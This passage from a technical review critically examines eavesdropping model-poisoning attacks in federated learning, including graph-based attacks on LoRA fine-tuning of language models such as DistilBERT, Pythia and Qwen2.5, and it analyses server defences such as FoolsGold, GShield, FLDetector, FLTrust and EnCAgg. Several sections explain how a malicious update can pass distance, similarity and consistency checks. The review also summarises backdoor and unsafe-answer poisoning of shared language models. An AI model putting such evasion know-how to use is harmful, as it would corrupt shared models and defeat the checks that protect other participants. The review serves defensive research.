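Overhearing five clients leaves 59% less error than overhearing one, and overhearing ten leaves 75% less. For Min-Sum the benefit levels off even sooner, and an attacker who overhears all 25 clients can push only a fifth further than one who overhears three. If the graph attacks worked like Min-Sum, accuracy should fall steeply as the attacker overhears the first few clients and hardly at all after the tenth.

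### Estimating the similarities between parameters

The graph attacks don't use the average directly. Li and colleagues explain their results by saying that an attacker who overhears more models captures more of the correlations among them.

For the parameter graph, this is true in principle. Let $X$ be the table of overheard updates, with $n$ rows and $M$ columns, and divide each column by its length to get $\tilde X$. The matrix of cosine similarities is then

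$$K = \tilde X^\top \tilde X, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(K) \le n$$

because multiplying two matrices can't produce a higher rank than either of them has. The rank is the number of independent patterns in the matrix. With 300 parameters, the graph has 44,850 pairs of parameters, but if the attacker has overheard three clients, it calculates all these similarities from 900 numbers, and they contain at most three independent patterns. With 25 clients, there can be 25 patterns, which is still far fewer than 300. (Leaving out each parameter's similarity to itself can raise the rank, but it adds no information.)

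A small sample also makes unrelated parameters look similar. If two parameters change independently of each other and their changes average zero, the typical size of their cosine similarity across $n$ clients is $1/\sqrt n$. That is 0.58 for three clients, 0.45 for five and 0.20 for 25. An attacker who has overheard three clients can't tell whether a similarity of 0.6 reflects the data or arose by chance.

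This argument applies to updates, but the 2024 attack uses whole local models. When the clients' changes are small, the paper's graph of whole models mostly shows the signs of the global model's parameters, so overhearing 25 clients instead of one should add little to it. That makes a fall of 25% or more harder to explain.

The client graph has no such limit on its rank, because each overheard client adds a node. It grows from three edges with three clients to 300 edges with 25. But a larger graph doesn't let the attacker move the global model further. Take the earlier case in which the attack's coefficients $q_j$ and their squares both add up to 1, and the benign models differ from a common part by perpendicular deviations of length $r$. The squared distance from the malicious model to the average of all $N$ benign models is then

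$$\|w^a-\bar w\|^2 = r^2\left(\sum_j q_j^2 - \frac2N\sum_j q_j + \frac1N\right) = r^2\left(1-\frac1N\right)$$

The number of overheard clients doesn't appear in the result. With 25 benign clients, the malicious model is 0.98$r$ from their average whether the attacker overhears three of them or all 25. Any honest model is also 0.98$r$ from that average.

More clients give the attacker more directions to choose from. The $n$ coefficients have to satisfy two conditions, which leaves one free choice with three clients and 23 with 25 clients. But without data, the attacker can't tell which directions do the most harm. The parameter-graph attack has the same weakness, because its corrected form rotates a single overheard model, and the other clients can affect only the direction.

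### Overhearing a single client

Li and colleagues say that the 2024 attack still works, though less well, if the attacker overhears only one model. They report a fall of 27.4% between one overheard client and 25, but that fall could occur whether the attack did substantial damage at one client or none at all. To show that the attack works with one client, they would have to compare that result with training without an attack.

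The equations make the claim doubtful. With one overheard model, each column of $X$ contains a single number, so the cosine similarity of two parameters is

$$\frac{w_m w_{m'}}{|w_m|\,|w_{m'}|} = \pm 1$$

When the attacker overhears only one client, the similarity between two parameters is 1 if they have the same sign, −1 if they have opposite signs, and undefined if either is zero. There is only one client, so the attacker can't see how parameters vary together across clients. The graph of 44,850 pairs contains only the signs of 300 numbers, which the attacker could read directly from the overheard model.

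With one overheard client, the encoder's problem with negative similarities also becomes almost unavoidable. With 100, 200 or 300 parameters, none of them zero, the calculation as published works only if all the parameters have the same sign or exactly half are positive. The experiments' code must handle negative similarities in some other way.

Even if the network rebuilt the graph perfectly, the graph Fourier basis would be largely arbitrary. For example, if 160 of 300 parameters are positive and 140 are negative, 159 of the Laplacian's 300 eigenvalues are exactly 20 and 139 are exactly −20. When many eigenvectors share an eigenvalue, any rotation of them is equally valid, so the software's choice among them is unrelated to the data. If the software chooses differently for the real and rebuilt graphs, the attacker sends the overheard model with its parameters scrambled. This could do harm,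 but it would be closer to sending random noise of the right length than to imitating correlations.

The client-graph attack needs at least three overheard clients to send anything other than one of their models or its negative. The 2023 test starts with three, though Li and colleagues don't give this as the reason.

### Which clients the attacker overhears

The formula for the sampling error assumes that the attacker overhears a random selection of clients. But a radio receiver picks up the nearest clients, which may well have similar data. For instance, two sensors in the same room record much the same events.

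Suppose 20 of 25 benign clients have one kind of data, and each of their updates raises a parameter by 0.10. The other five have another kind, and each of their updates raises it by 0.60. The average change is 0.20. An attacker near the larger group estimates the average at 0.10, whether it overhears one of these clients or all 20. If it tries to cancel the benign clients' progress, it sends a change only half as large as it needs. An attacker that overhears one client from each group and knows the group sizes can calculate the average exactly from two models.

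Which clients the attacker overhears matters even without such groups. Of the six pairs among the four benign clients in the earlier example, two average exactly 1.20, the average of all four, while none of the four trios does. But the pair 1.10 and 1.18 misses by 0.06, which is worse than any trio. The number of overheard clients determines the typical error, but luck or location can easily make a larger difference for a particular attacker.

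An attacker sometimes needs to overhear only one client. In the Mimic attack, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the attacker copies one benign update, which gives that client more influence and the others less. If five attackers copy one of 25 benign clients, that client's data gets a fifth of the total weight instead of a 25th. This distorts the global model only if the chosen client's data is unusual, and overhearing more clients improves the attacker's chance of finding such a client. If the clients' values for a parameter follow a normal distribution, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of ten 1.54 and the highest of 25 1.97. The gains from overhearing each additional client also shrink here, but more slowly than when the attacker is estimating the mean.

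The 2024 attack does the opposite, because it selects clients close to the average. It also limits their total distance from the average, so it may not use every overheard model. Li and colleagues report neither the limit nor the number of models used. The average is defined over all benign clients, so an attacker who overhears only some of them would have to estimate it.

In 2025, Cai and colleagues made the distance limit depend on the overheard clients. Their attacker sets it to the average distance between the overheard updates and the previous global update. If four clients' updates are at distances of 1, 1, 1 and 5, an attacker who overhears the first three gets a limit of 1, and one who overhears all four gets a limit of 2. An attacker who overhears only the last gets a limit of 5 and can attack most aggressively, but the server may then reject the attacker's update.

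Neither overhearing test shows how much such differences matter. Li and colleagues don't say in either paper how they divided the images among the clients, or which clients the attacker overheard at each step. If a client with unusual data joined the overheard group at some step, the curve could drop there because of that client's data rather than the number of clients overheard.

### Partial knowledge in other attacks

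Other studies also compare attackers with different amounts of knowledge, but often only at the extremes. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, for example, tests attackers who intercept every benign upload and attackers who intercept none.

*Find a Scapegoat* (2025) compares full with partial knowledge in a membership inference attack, where attackers poison the shared model to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attackers' accuracy was at most 8.0% lower with partial knowledge, whichever defence the server used and whether or not the data was IID. That suggests diminishing returns, as sampling theory predicts. But two levels of knowledge aren't enough to show where overhearing more clients stops helping much, and an attack on privacy may need different information from one that aims to lower the model's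 accuracy.

When several clients cooperate in an attack, the number of attackers often determines how many honest updates they can see. *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank* (2024) describes *A Little Is Enough* as an attack of this kind. Each extra attacker then adds both an observed update and a malicious upload, so a test that varies the number of attackers can't separate the two effects.

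In their 2026 attack, Cai and colleagues use separate symbols for the number of observed updates, $B$, and the number of benign clients, $I$. But their experiments have five benign clients and two attackers, and they report no test in which $B$ changes.

*Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) doesn't vary the number of overheard clients either, but it shows how to organise such tests. It has separate experiments for the share of malicious clients (5% to 20%), the total number of clients (50 to 200), how much the clients' data differs, and the fraction of clients the server selects each round.

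### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A controlled test would vary only the number of overheard clients, for example using 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 25. Every run would have 25 benign clients and one attacker with a fixed weight of 1/26, and would use the same division of the data, starting model, number of rounds and number of parameters in the graph.

For each number of overheard clients, the experimenters would draw many random groups of that size and repeat the training with each. There are 53,130 ways to choose five clients out of 25, so testing one group would reveal little about the effect of overhearing five. Twenty or thirty groups would be practical with models as small as support vector machines. Each attacker should overhear the same group in every round, because an attacker whose group changed would gradually overhear all the clients.

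The test also needs a result for zero overheard clients. The graph attacks can't run without an overheard model, so this result has to come from other attacks, such as random noise or XFED, the attack by Mouri and colleagues that uses no other client's updates. All the malicious models should be the same distance from the global model. Otherwise, an attacker who overhears more clients might do more damage simply by sending a model farther from the global one.

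Two further controls would test Li and colleagues' explanation. In the first, the attacker overhears 25 clients but builds its graph from only three, while everything else in the attack uses all 25. If the damage stays the same, the additional correlations aren't responsible for it. In the second, the attacker subtracts the last global model from each local model before calculating similarities. The number of clients should then matter more, because the similarities would reflect what the clients learned in that round.

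The experimenters should run all of these experiments once with IID data and once with data that differs strongly between clients, and test groups of neighbouring clients as well as random ones. They should report accuracy without an attack, in percentage points, and the spread between groups of the same size. If accuracy varies more between two groups of five clients than between the averages for five and ten, then which clients the attacker overhears matters more than how many.

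## Overheard updates in federated fine-tuning of language models

Li and colleagues built parameter graphs of at most 300 parameters, but even a small language model has tens of millions. In 2025 and 2026, Cai and colleagues adapted the graph attack to language models that several clients fine-tune together. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular task, here sorting news articles or questions by topic. Uploading a whole language model each round would be slow over a wireless connection, so the clients train and send a much smaller set of parameters.

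### Low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original model unchanged and trains two small matrices for each layer it adapts. If the layer originally multiplies its input by a matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the fine-tuned layer uses

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$, called the rank, is much smaller than $d$ and $k$. All clients already have $W_0$, so they only need to exchange $A$ and $B$.

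DistilBERT, a language model with about 67 million parameters, contains many 768 × 768 matrices, each with 589,824 entries. At rank 8, $A$ and $B$ have 6,144 entries each, so a client trains 12,288 numbers for each matrix, one forty-eighth of the full number.

For DistilBERT at rank 8, Cai and colleagues list 888,580 trainable parameters, or 1.31% of the total. This number exactly matches 24 pairs of LoRA matrices (294,912 parameters) plus the output layers that choose among four categories (593,668 parameters). If that is the breakdown, two thirds of the parameters the clients train aren't part of LoRA. At four bytes per parameter, an upload takes about 3.6 megabytes, compared with 268 for the whole model, which also makes it quicker to overhear.

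LoRA complicates averaging because, if the server averages the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately, multiplying the results doesn't give the average of the clients' products. Suppose both matrices are single numbers, and one client sends $A=B=1$ while another sends $A=B=3$. The products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but the product of the averages is 2 × 2 = 4.

An attacker can remove a layer's entire adaptation by cancelling only one of its two matrices. For example, if four benign clients send $A=B=1$ and an attacker sends $A=1$ and $B=-4$, the average $B$ is zero.

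In Cai and colleagues' equations, the clients avoid this problem by uploading the product $BA$. But they use LoRA to save bandwidth, and uploading the product would save none, since for the layer described above it again has 589,824 entries. It is therefore unclear whether their attacker overhears the two small matrices or the large product.

### Choosing 1,000 parameters for the graph

Even with LoRA, a full parameter graph is too large to fit in memory. A single adapted layer with 12,288 parameters has about 75 million pairs. For all 888,580 trainable parameters, the table of similarities would have 790 billion entries and take up 3.2 terabytes, about 40 times the memory of the 80-gigabyte graphics card that Cai and colleagues used.

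Model size matters much less for a client graph, such as the one in *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models*, a July 2025 overview article by mostly the same team. A graph of four benign clients has four nodes and six pairs, however large the model is.

The attack that Cai and colleagues published in November 2025 and revised in February 2026 uses a parameter graph, but they don't explain how they reduced it to a manageable size. Their May 2026 attack, AugMP (Augmented Model maniPulation), uses a graph that covers only selected LoRA parameters, 500 or 1,000 of them in the experiments. A graph of 1,000 parameters needs a table of only a million entries, but it covers 0.11% of DistilBERT's trainable parameters at rank 8.

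The paper does not explain how the attacker selects these parameters, and the choice could matter a great deal. Changing 1,000 parameters in the output layer could easily change the model's predictions, while changing as many in an early layer might have very little effect.

The equations also don't cover the other 99.9% of the update. The attacker could fill it with zeros, one client's values, or the average of the overheard updates. Zeros would give the update an unusually small norm, and the average would bring it unusually close to the global update. The attacker might also change the remaining parameters in a later step, and the graph would then provide only a tiny part of the malicious update.

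### From recombination to optimisation

The newer attacks work on updates instead of whole local models. In the 2025 attack, the distance limit also changes with the average distance of the overheard updates, so it can shrink as the clients' updates become more alike.

AugMP adds a further step. The graph autoencoder and the recombination of Fourier bases now produce only a first version of the malicious update. The attacker then adjusts this version to maximise

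$$F(w^g) - \lambda(d-d_T) - \theta(\delta-\delta_T) - \frac{\rho_\lambda}{2}(d-d_T)^2 - \frac{\rho_\theta}{2}(\delta-\delta_T)^2$$

Here $F$ is the global loss, $d$ is the malicious update's distance from the global update, and $\delta$ is its cosine similarity to the benign updates. The limits on $d$ and $\delta$ are $d_T$ and $\delta_T$. The multipliers are $\lambda$ and $\theta$, and the two $\rho$ values set the strength of the quadratic penalties. This is an augmented Lagrangian, an ordinary Lagrangian with those penalties added.

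The squared terms penalize large violations much more heavily. Suppose the distance limit is 2, $\lambda$ is 1 and $\rho_\lambda$ is 2. A malicious update at distance 3 receives a penalty of 1 from the linear term and 1 from the squared term. At distance 5, the penalties are 3 and 9. AugMP also corrects the sign in the rule for changing $\lambda$.

As printed, however, the squared term also penalises an update well within the limit. With a limit of 2, the penalty is 1 at distance 1, just as it is at distance 3. Versions of this method for upper limits normally switch the penalty off once the constraint is comfortably satisfied. Here the penalty pulls the malicious update towards the limit from both sides. If the limit is close to the typical distance of honest updates, the malicious update will end up at about that distance too.

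Cai and colleagues assume that every client knows both limits because the attacker is a registered participant. This assumption favors the attacker, since a server does not need to publish the thresholds it uses to reject updates.

### The attacker's labelled data

The earlier attackers had no way to calculate the global loss they wanted to maximise. AugMP calculates this loss on "an independent testing dataset", but the description of the attacker mentions no such data, only knowledge of the global updates and some of the benign updates.

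An attacker with labelled examples can calculate, without a graph, how to change each parameter to make the model worse. AdaPA, the intercepting attack from the study of local differential privacy, does much the same.

Overhearing is clearly useful in AugMP because the attacker can't calculate the loss of the next global model without knowing what the server will average with the malicious update. An attacker who has heard every benign update can calculate that loss exactly for a given malicious update, while one who has heard only some of them has to estimate the rest.

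In their equations, Cai and colleagues describe the attacker's dataset as the one "used to evaluate the aggregated global LLM", which suggests that it contains the same test examples they use to measure accuracy. If so, the attacker is optimising directly against the final measurement, and the damage could be smaller on other examples.

### Turning business news into sports

The July 2025 overview tests a targeted attack, unlike the other studies of graph attacks described here. Six clients, two of them malicious, fine-tuned DistilBERT for 20 rounds on AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories. The attackers wanted the model to label business articles as sports if they contained financial words such as "stock" or "earnings".

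At first the attackers behaved almost honestly, and fewer than 2% of the targeted articles were mislabelled. Later that share rose to 60%, while overall accuracy stayed around 83%. The server checked the cosine similarity of the updates against a threshold that changed over time, but the malicious updates always passed.

*Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* presents 83% accuracy as a sign that the attack preserves the model's general performance, but the text gives no accuracy without the attack for comparison. In the team's next study, DistilBERT reached about 92% on the same dataset without an attack. The attack may well have lowered overall accuracy, but the nine-point gap doesn't measure by how much, because the two experiments differ in length and number of clients.

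The described method also lacks a step that would make the model label business articles as sports. It is designed to harm the global model in general, within a limit on detectability, and it trains its autoencoder to reconstruct the client graph badly. Neither objective identifies business articles or the sports label. The attackers must have used further information, most likely labelled articles, and an attacker with such articles could have trained on them with the wrong label.

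### Results on DistilBERT and Pythia

In the 2025 study as revised in February 2026, Cai and colleagues measured overall accuracy instead. Two of seven clients were malicious, and training ran for 50 rounds on AG News. The comparison attacks were *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts the benign average slightly, and random noise drawn from a normal distribution fitted to the benign updates. The study used DistilBERT and Pythia, a model with about 160 million parameters. Global accuracy was as follows:

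| | DistilBERT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 92.0% | 89.4% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 89.5% | 86.8% |
| Random noise | 89.4% | 86.3% |
| Graph attack | 81.7% | Fluctuated between 25% and 70% |

The damage to Pythia is severe, since guessing among four equally common categories would give 25%. For DistilBERT, the comparison somewhat overstates the damage, because 92.0% is where accuracy settled without an attack, while the other three figures are averages over the whole run, including the early rounds when the model was still learning. The graph attack slowed early learning, which lowers its average even if the final accuracy was higher than 81.7%.

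The two comparison attacks are also weak under plain averaging. For two attackers among seven clients, the formula in *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift of 0.57 standard deviations. Since the attackers have two sevenths of the weight, the global update moves by 0.16 standard deviations. The other attack, random noise centred on the benign average, has no harmful direction.

Cai and colleagues used the same two comparisons for AugMP. They took the noise attack from Fang and colleagues' paper and the MPAF paper, but did not run the main attacks from either. Those attacks were among the most damaging under plain averaging in Mouri and colleagues' tests on images. They are easier to detect than the graph attack, but running them would have shown how much damage the graph attack sacrifices to avoid detection.

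### AugMP on three models

For AugMP, Cai and colleagues again used five benign clients and two attackers for 50 rounds. They added Qwen2.5, with about 500 million parameters, and Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions in ten categories. The clients' data was strongly non-IID. These are the reported falls in accuracy, apparently in percentage points:

| | DistilBERT | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
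| AG News, global model | 10 | 26 | 5.8 |
| AG News, average local model | 12 | 22 | 9 |
| Yahoo! Answers, global model | 8.1 | 13 | 11 |
| Yahoo! Answers, average local model | 7.2 | 3.5 | 5.1 |

Larger models weren't consistently safer. Qwen2.5 lost the least global accuracy on AG News, but DistilBERT lost the least on Yahoo! Answers. The comparison covers only three models, which also differ in design and training, so it can't show how the damage depends on size.

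Cai and colleagues interpret the drops in the local models' performance as harm that spreads from the global model to every client. That fits AG News, where the local models did about as badly as the global one. On Yahoo! Answers, the global Pythia model lost 13 points but the local ones lost only 3.5, so training on the clients' own data seems to have repaired most of the damage before the next upload.

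Some of the fall in accuracy may come from having fewer benign clients. The settings list five to seven benign clients and zero to two attackers, so the attack-free runs probably had seven. The attacked model would then have learned from two fewer datasets, which matters when each client has different data. This is unlikely to explain the larger falls, because accuracy fell by only about three points under the two comparison attacks in the 2025 study, which presumably had the same disadvantage.

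A separate test on Yahoo! Answers varied the rank, and therefore the number of trainable parameters. Accuracy under attack was as follows, with attack-free accuracy available only at rank 8:

| | DistilBERT | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, no attack | 70.9% | 64.0% | 68.3% |
| Rank 8 | 63.3% | 49.1% | 53.9% |
| Rank 32 | 63.5% | 44.8% | 56.2% |
| Rank 128 | 61.2% | 53.3% | 59.4% |
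| Rank 256 | Not tested | Not tested | 60.2% |
| All parameters | 52.6% | 52.4% | Not tested |

Under attack, more trainable parameters made DistilBERT less accurate and Qwen2.5 more accurate, while Pythia's accuracy fell and then recovered. Cai and colleagues attribute DistilBERT's result to the larger space the attacker can manipulate, and Qwen2.5's to its greater ability to adapt. But changing the rank can also change accuracy without an attack. Separating that effect from a change in vulnerability to the attack would require an attack-free run for each row.

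At rank 8, accuracy falls by 7.6, 15.0 and 14.4 points in this table, compared with 8.1, 13 and 11 in the previous one. Final accuracy and an average over rounds could differ by this much, but Cai and colleagues don't explain the difference. They also don't say how many times they repeated the runs.

They illustrate the harm with two business articles that the poisoned Qwen2.5 mislabelled and gave fluent explanations for its labels. One was about high petrol prices and weak sales at Walmart, which the model labelled world news on the grounds that Walmart operates globally. That article might confuse an unpoisoned model too, and without an unpoisoned model's answers for comparison, the examples don't show that the attack caused the mistakes.

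### Distance and similarity to honest updates

In the plots for AugMP, the malicious and benign updates largely overlap in distance from the global update and in cosine similarity. Updates from the random noise attack are much farther from the global update than the benign ones, and those from *A Little Is Enough* are much closer. Cai and colleagues conclude that a server could detect both of these attacks more easily than AugMP.

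Whether *A Little Is Enough* passes depends on the check. Li and colleagues treated the same closeness as a sign of stealth in their 2023 and 2024 attacks. The distance rule described for AugMP rejects only updates that are too far away, so *A Little Is Enough* would pass it too.

In the July 2025 overview, the server rejects updates whose similarity is too low, whereas in AugMP it rejects those whose similarity is too high, on the theory that attackers may coordinate. The attack in *A Little Is Enough* would pass the older check but might fail the newer one. AugMP's upper limit alone would admit an update with a similarity of −1, which points directly away from all the benign ones, and only the squared penalty discourages such an update.

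The overlap in distance doesn't require a graph, because the squared penalty pulls the malicious update towards the distance limit wherever it starts. But the distances make the reported damage easier to believe than in the 2023 study. In one AugMP test, the benign updates were mostly between 1.7 and 2.3 from the global update. If both attackers send the same update at distance 2, they can shift the global update by up to 0.8 in a single round. In the 2023 experiment on MNIST, the corresponding maximum shift was 0.002.

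The AugMP paper reports no experiment with Krum, the trimmed mean or a working distance filter. The server averages every update, as in the studies on image classifiers.

### Removing the graph or the penalty

Cai and colleagues tested AugMP on AG News with one component removed at a time, which the earlier studies of graph attacks didn't do. In one test, they removed the graph and built the malicious update from the average of the benign updates. They report that this reduced the damage by about 12% on DistilBERT and 20% on Pythia.

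These numbers are hard to interpret. If they are percentage points, the reduction on DistilBERT is larger than the full attack's ten points of damage, so the model would have been more accurate under attack than without one. If they are shares of the damage, the graph contributed only about one point on DistilBERT and five on Pythia.

Without the graph, the malicious updates were also about 60% closer to the global update than the benign ones. The squared penalty should have pushed them towards the limit. Either this version of the attack skipped the optimisation, or the optimisation barely changed the starting point. If the attack skipped it, the test removed two components at once and can't show what the graph contributes. Running the same optimisation from one honest update, and again from a random graph, would be more informative.

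Removing the penalty reduced the damage by about 7% on DistilBERT and 16% on Pythia, even though it left the attacker with fewer restrictions. Without the penalty, the distances of the malicious updates ranged from 1.0 to 2.8, so some were much closer to the global update than any typical benign update. The penalty may have helped the attack by preventing the malicious updates from becoming too small.

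### Attacks that don't need other clients' updates

Cai and colleagues review four attacks on federated fine-tuning by other groups. As they describe them, none requires overhearing another client's update:

- In *PEFT-as-an-Attack!* (2024), the attackers train their local models on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, so that the global model learns to give unsafe answers.
- *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) has a similar aim. The attackers get unsafe training data from public sources or generate it with another language model.
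- *Silent Penetrator* (2025) describes a backdoor attack. The attacker uses features of benign examples to generate poisoned ones, so it needs some access to data but not to updates.
- *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026) targets LoRA directly. The attacker sends two altered matrices whose product disrupts training.

Three of these attacks are designed to cause unsafe answers or plant hidden triggers rather than lower accuracy, so their results can't be compared directly with AugMP's. They show that an attacker can poison a shared language model with ordinary training data, which is much easier to obtain than readable uploads from other clients. The attack on LoRA's two matrices has the goal closest to AugMP's, so it would make a useful comparison.

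All the evidence for the graph attacks on language models described here comes from one connected group of researchers. Hanlin Cai, Kai Li and three others co-wrote all three studies, and Li also co-wrote the earlier work on graph attacks against image classifiers. In all the experiments, the models sort short texts into categories, and attackers make up 29% or 33% of the clients. The largest model has half a billion parameters, although the researchers present the attacks as a threat to models with billions. The attacker can also overhear at most five benign updates, which is very little data for estimating the half a million similarities among 1,000 parameters.

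## How servers can detect or limit the attack

Servers usually try to detect malicious updates by looking for ones that lie far from the others. An attacker that has overheard benign updates knows how far apart they normally are, so it can keep its own update within that distance while pointing it in a harmful direction.

### A harmful update at an ordinary distance

Suppose four benign updates have an average $\bar v$ of length 2. Each differs from $\bar v$ by a vector of length 3 at right angles to $\bar v$, and all four updates are equally far apart. A fifth client with the same weight sends $-\tfrac12\bar v$. This update points in the opposite direction to $\bar v$, but it is also 3 away from $\bar v$, just as the benign updates are.

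Under plain averaging, the global update becomes $0.7\,\bar v$, so training slows by 30%. The malicious update is 2.4 away from the global update and the honest ones are 3.06 away, so a filter for distant updates would reject the honest clients first. Krum does even worse, because it selects the malicious update and the model moves backwards. That update is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to each other, so its Krum score is 36, lower than their 42. To construct it, the attacker needs only the average and spread of the honest updates.

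A server could detect this attacker from the direction of its update, which has a cosine similarity of −0.55 to each honest update, while two honest updates have a similarity of 0.08. But an attacker can also imitate the direction of honest updates. *Can We Trust the Similarity Measurement in Federated Learning?* (2023) reports weaknesses in all three common measures: an update's length, Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. AugMP's malicious updates overlapped with honest ones in both distance and similarity.

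### Updates that are too similar

An attacker who averages overheard updates removes much of what is specific to each client, so the result resembles all of them. Suppose honest updates share a common part and otherwise differ at random. If two of them have a cosine similarity of $s$, the average of many has a similarity of about $\sqrt s$ to each. For $s=0.25$, that is 0.5. Cai and colleagues saw this effect when they removed the graph from AugMP and started from the benign average instead. The malicious updates were then about 80% more similar to the others than benign updates were.

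Cai and colleagues' defence model includes an upper similarity limit that could catch such updates. The limit applies to a score that combines an update's similarities to all the other updates. They didn't run it as a filter, so it has no measured detection or false-alarm rate.

FoolsGold, an earlier defence, also treats high similarity as suspicious because it assumes that malicious clients send similar updates (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, *GShield*, 2025). The server adds up each client's updates over past rounds, calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of sums, and reduces the weight of clients whose sums are very similar. This works best when one attacker runs many clients with the same goal.

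A lone eavesdropper has no second malicious client sending similar updates. In the earlier three-client example, the parameter-graph attack could turn client A's update into (2.91, 0.60, 3.49), whose highest similarity to any honest update is 0.81. The similarity between A and C is 0.98, and B's highest similarity to another honest client is 0.87. If this were the first round, FoolsGold would give the malicious client the most weight and A and C the least. An attacker could also copy one benign client in every round. FoolsGold would then reduce the weight of both, suppressing the honest client's contribution.

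### What a lower limit on distance costs honest clients

In Li and colleagues' experiments, the malicious models were closer to the global model than the honest ones, so a server could reject updates that are too close as well as those that are too far away. If honest updates' distances from the global model follow a normal distribution, an upper limit two standard deviations above the mean rejects 2.3% of honest updates. Adding a lower limit two standard deviations below the mean doubles this to 4.6%. With 25 honest clients, the server would reject about 1.1 honest updates per round instead of 0.6.

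These losses would fall more heavily on clients with large weights, which pull the global model towards their own models, as the attacker does in the first section. If a client's weight is $a$, its distance from the global model is $1-a$ times its distance from the average of everyone else's models. Suppose one hospital has 400 patient records and four others have 100 each. If every hospital's model is equally far from the average of the others, the large hospital's distance from the global model is 0.5 times that distance, and each small hospital's is 0.875 times. A lower limit on this distance would reject the large hospital, which contributes half of the data, probably in every round.

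The attacker can easily avoid a lower limit on distance by adding random noise to its update until the distance is typical. In a model with many parameters, such noise is nearly perpendicular to the harmful direction, so it hardly weakens the attack.

### A baseline from attack-free rounds

GShield uses a two-sided test, but on similarity. It assumes that no client is malicious in the first few rounds. In each of these "safe rounds", the server takes the part of every client's gradient that belongs to the network's last layer, measures cosine similarities and divides the clients into two clusters. It treats the larger, denser cluster as benign and records the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its similarities. After the safe rounds, it accepts client $i$ only if

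$$\frac{|\mathrm{sim}_i-\mu|}{\sigma} \le z_\alpha$$

where $\mathrm{sim}_i$ is the client's similarity score and $z_\alpha$ is a cut-off. If honest scores follow a normal distribution, a cut-off of 1.96 rejects 5% of honest clients.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients and non-IID data. Malicious clients, 5% to 25% of the total, flipped labels in their training data to make the model mistake one class for another. The next table shows the share of the attacked class that the model still recognised on CIC-Darknet2020, a network traffic dataset, after five safe rounds. FLAME is another defence that clusters updates.

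| Malicious clients | Trimmed mean | FLAME | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.6% | 36.2% | 79.5% |
| 10% | 76.0% | 74.8% | 88.4% |
| 15% | 27.2% | 44.6% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 76.8% |

GShield's lead is very large when 20% or 25% of clients are malicious. But the trimmed mean did five times better with 10% malicious clients than with 5%, which suggests that results vary a lot between runs. The text also exaggerates in places. With 25% malicious clients on FashionMNIST, the stated improvement is about 412%, but the paper's table gives 92.3% for GShield and 88.8% for the best competitor. Sameera and colleagues mainly measured how well the model classified, rather than the shares of malicious and honest clients that GShield rejected.

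An eavesdropper could prepare for this defence by behaving honestly during the safe rounds, overhearing the other clients and estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ much as the server does. Since the server examines only the last layer, it could also send an honest last layer and alter the others.

### Consistency from round to round

FLDetector looks for clients whose updates don't fit their own past behaviour, according to Shome and Eiers. The server predicts each client's next update from its last one and from how far the global model has moved:

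$$\hat u_i^{\,t} = u_i^{\,t-1} + H\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

$H$ is an estimate of how quickly updates change as the model moves. For each client, the server averages the gap between predicted and actual updates over several rounds. If these averages form two distinct groups, the server treats the clients in the group with the larger averages as malicious.

In an earlier example, four benign clients sent 0.10, 0.18, 0.22 and 0.30 in one round and 0.04, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.24 in the next. If the global model rose by 0.20 in between and $H$ is −0.3, the server expects every update to fall by 0.06, and all four do. But if an eavesdropping attacker always sends a value just above the lowest benign one, first 0.11 and then 0.05, its update also falls by 0.06, because following the benign clients makes its updates consistent over time.

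The published graph attacks may be less consistent from round to round. Their uploads depend on the arbitrary signs of the basis vectors, and in the three-client example, changing a sign turned (1.03, 2.06, 2.12) into its opposite. If the signs changed between rounds, FLDetector would measure a large gap. An attacker could prevent this by choosing, in each round, the signs that bring its upload closest to the previous one.

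The method also needs recent updates from the same client. If the server picks a given phone only once in a thousand rounds, that phone's last update would be too old for a useful prediction.

### Trusted data and trusted clients

A server with a small, clean dataset can train on it and compare the clients' updates with its own. FLTrust does this with cosine similarity, as Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe in *EnCAgg* (2026). If $g_0$ is the server's update, client $i$ gets a trust score $s_i$, and the new global update is a weighted average of the rescaled client updates $g_i$:

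$$s_i=\max\{0,\cos(g_i,g_0)\}, \qquad g=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i}\sum_i s_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

An update that points away from the server's gets no weight, and the rescaling removes any advantage from sending a very long one. If the server's own update in the three-client example is (1, 2, 1), clients A, B and C get scores of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91. A reversed copy of client A's update, which would undo A's training, gets a score of zero. But the rotated update (2.91, 0.60, 3.49) gets 0.68, and its share of the total weight falls only from 25% to 19%.

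With high-dimensional models, a random rotation would usually produce an update almost at right angles to the server's, so the server would give it hardly any weight. Attackers would therefore have to keep much of the honest update's direction. This would reduce the harm they could do, as long as the server's data resembles the clients'. If it doesn't, the server will also give less weight to honest clients with unusual data.

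EnCAgg relies on trusted clients instead of trusted data. The server knows that at least two clients are benign, and each round works as follows:

1. The server projects all updates onto the two directions in which they vary most.
2. It uses the distance between two trusted clients as a radius and groups updates that lie within this radius of each other.
3. It identifies the benign group with the help of the trusted clients and removes the other groups. It also removes members of the benign group that are too far from every trusted client, but keeps isolated updates for now.
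4. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the benign group. These act as bridges, so that isolated honest updates nearby can join the group when the server repeats the grouping.
5. The server averages the real updates in the benign group.

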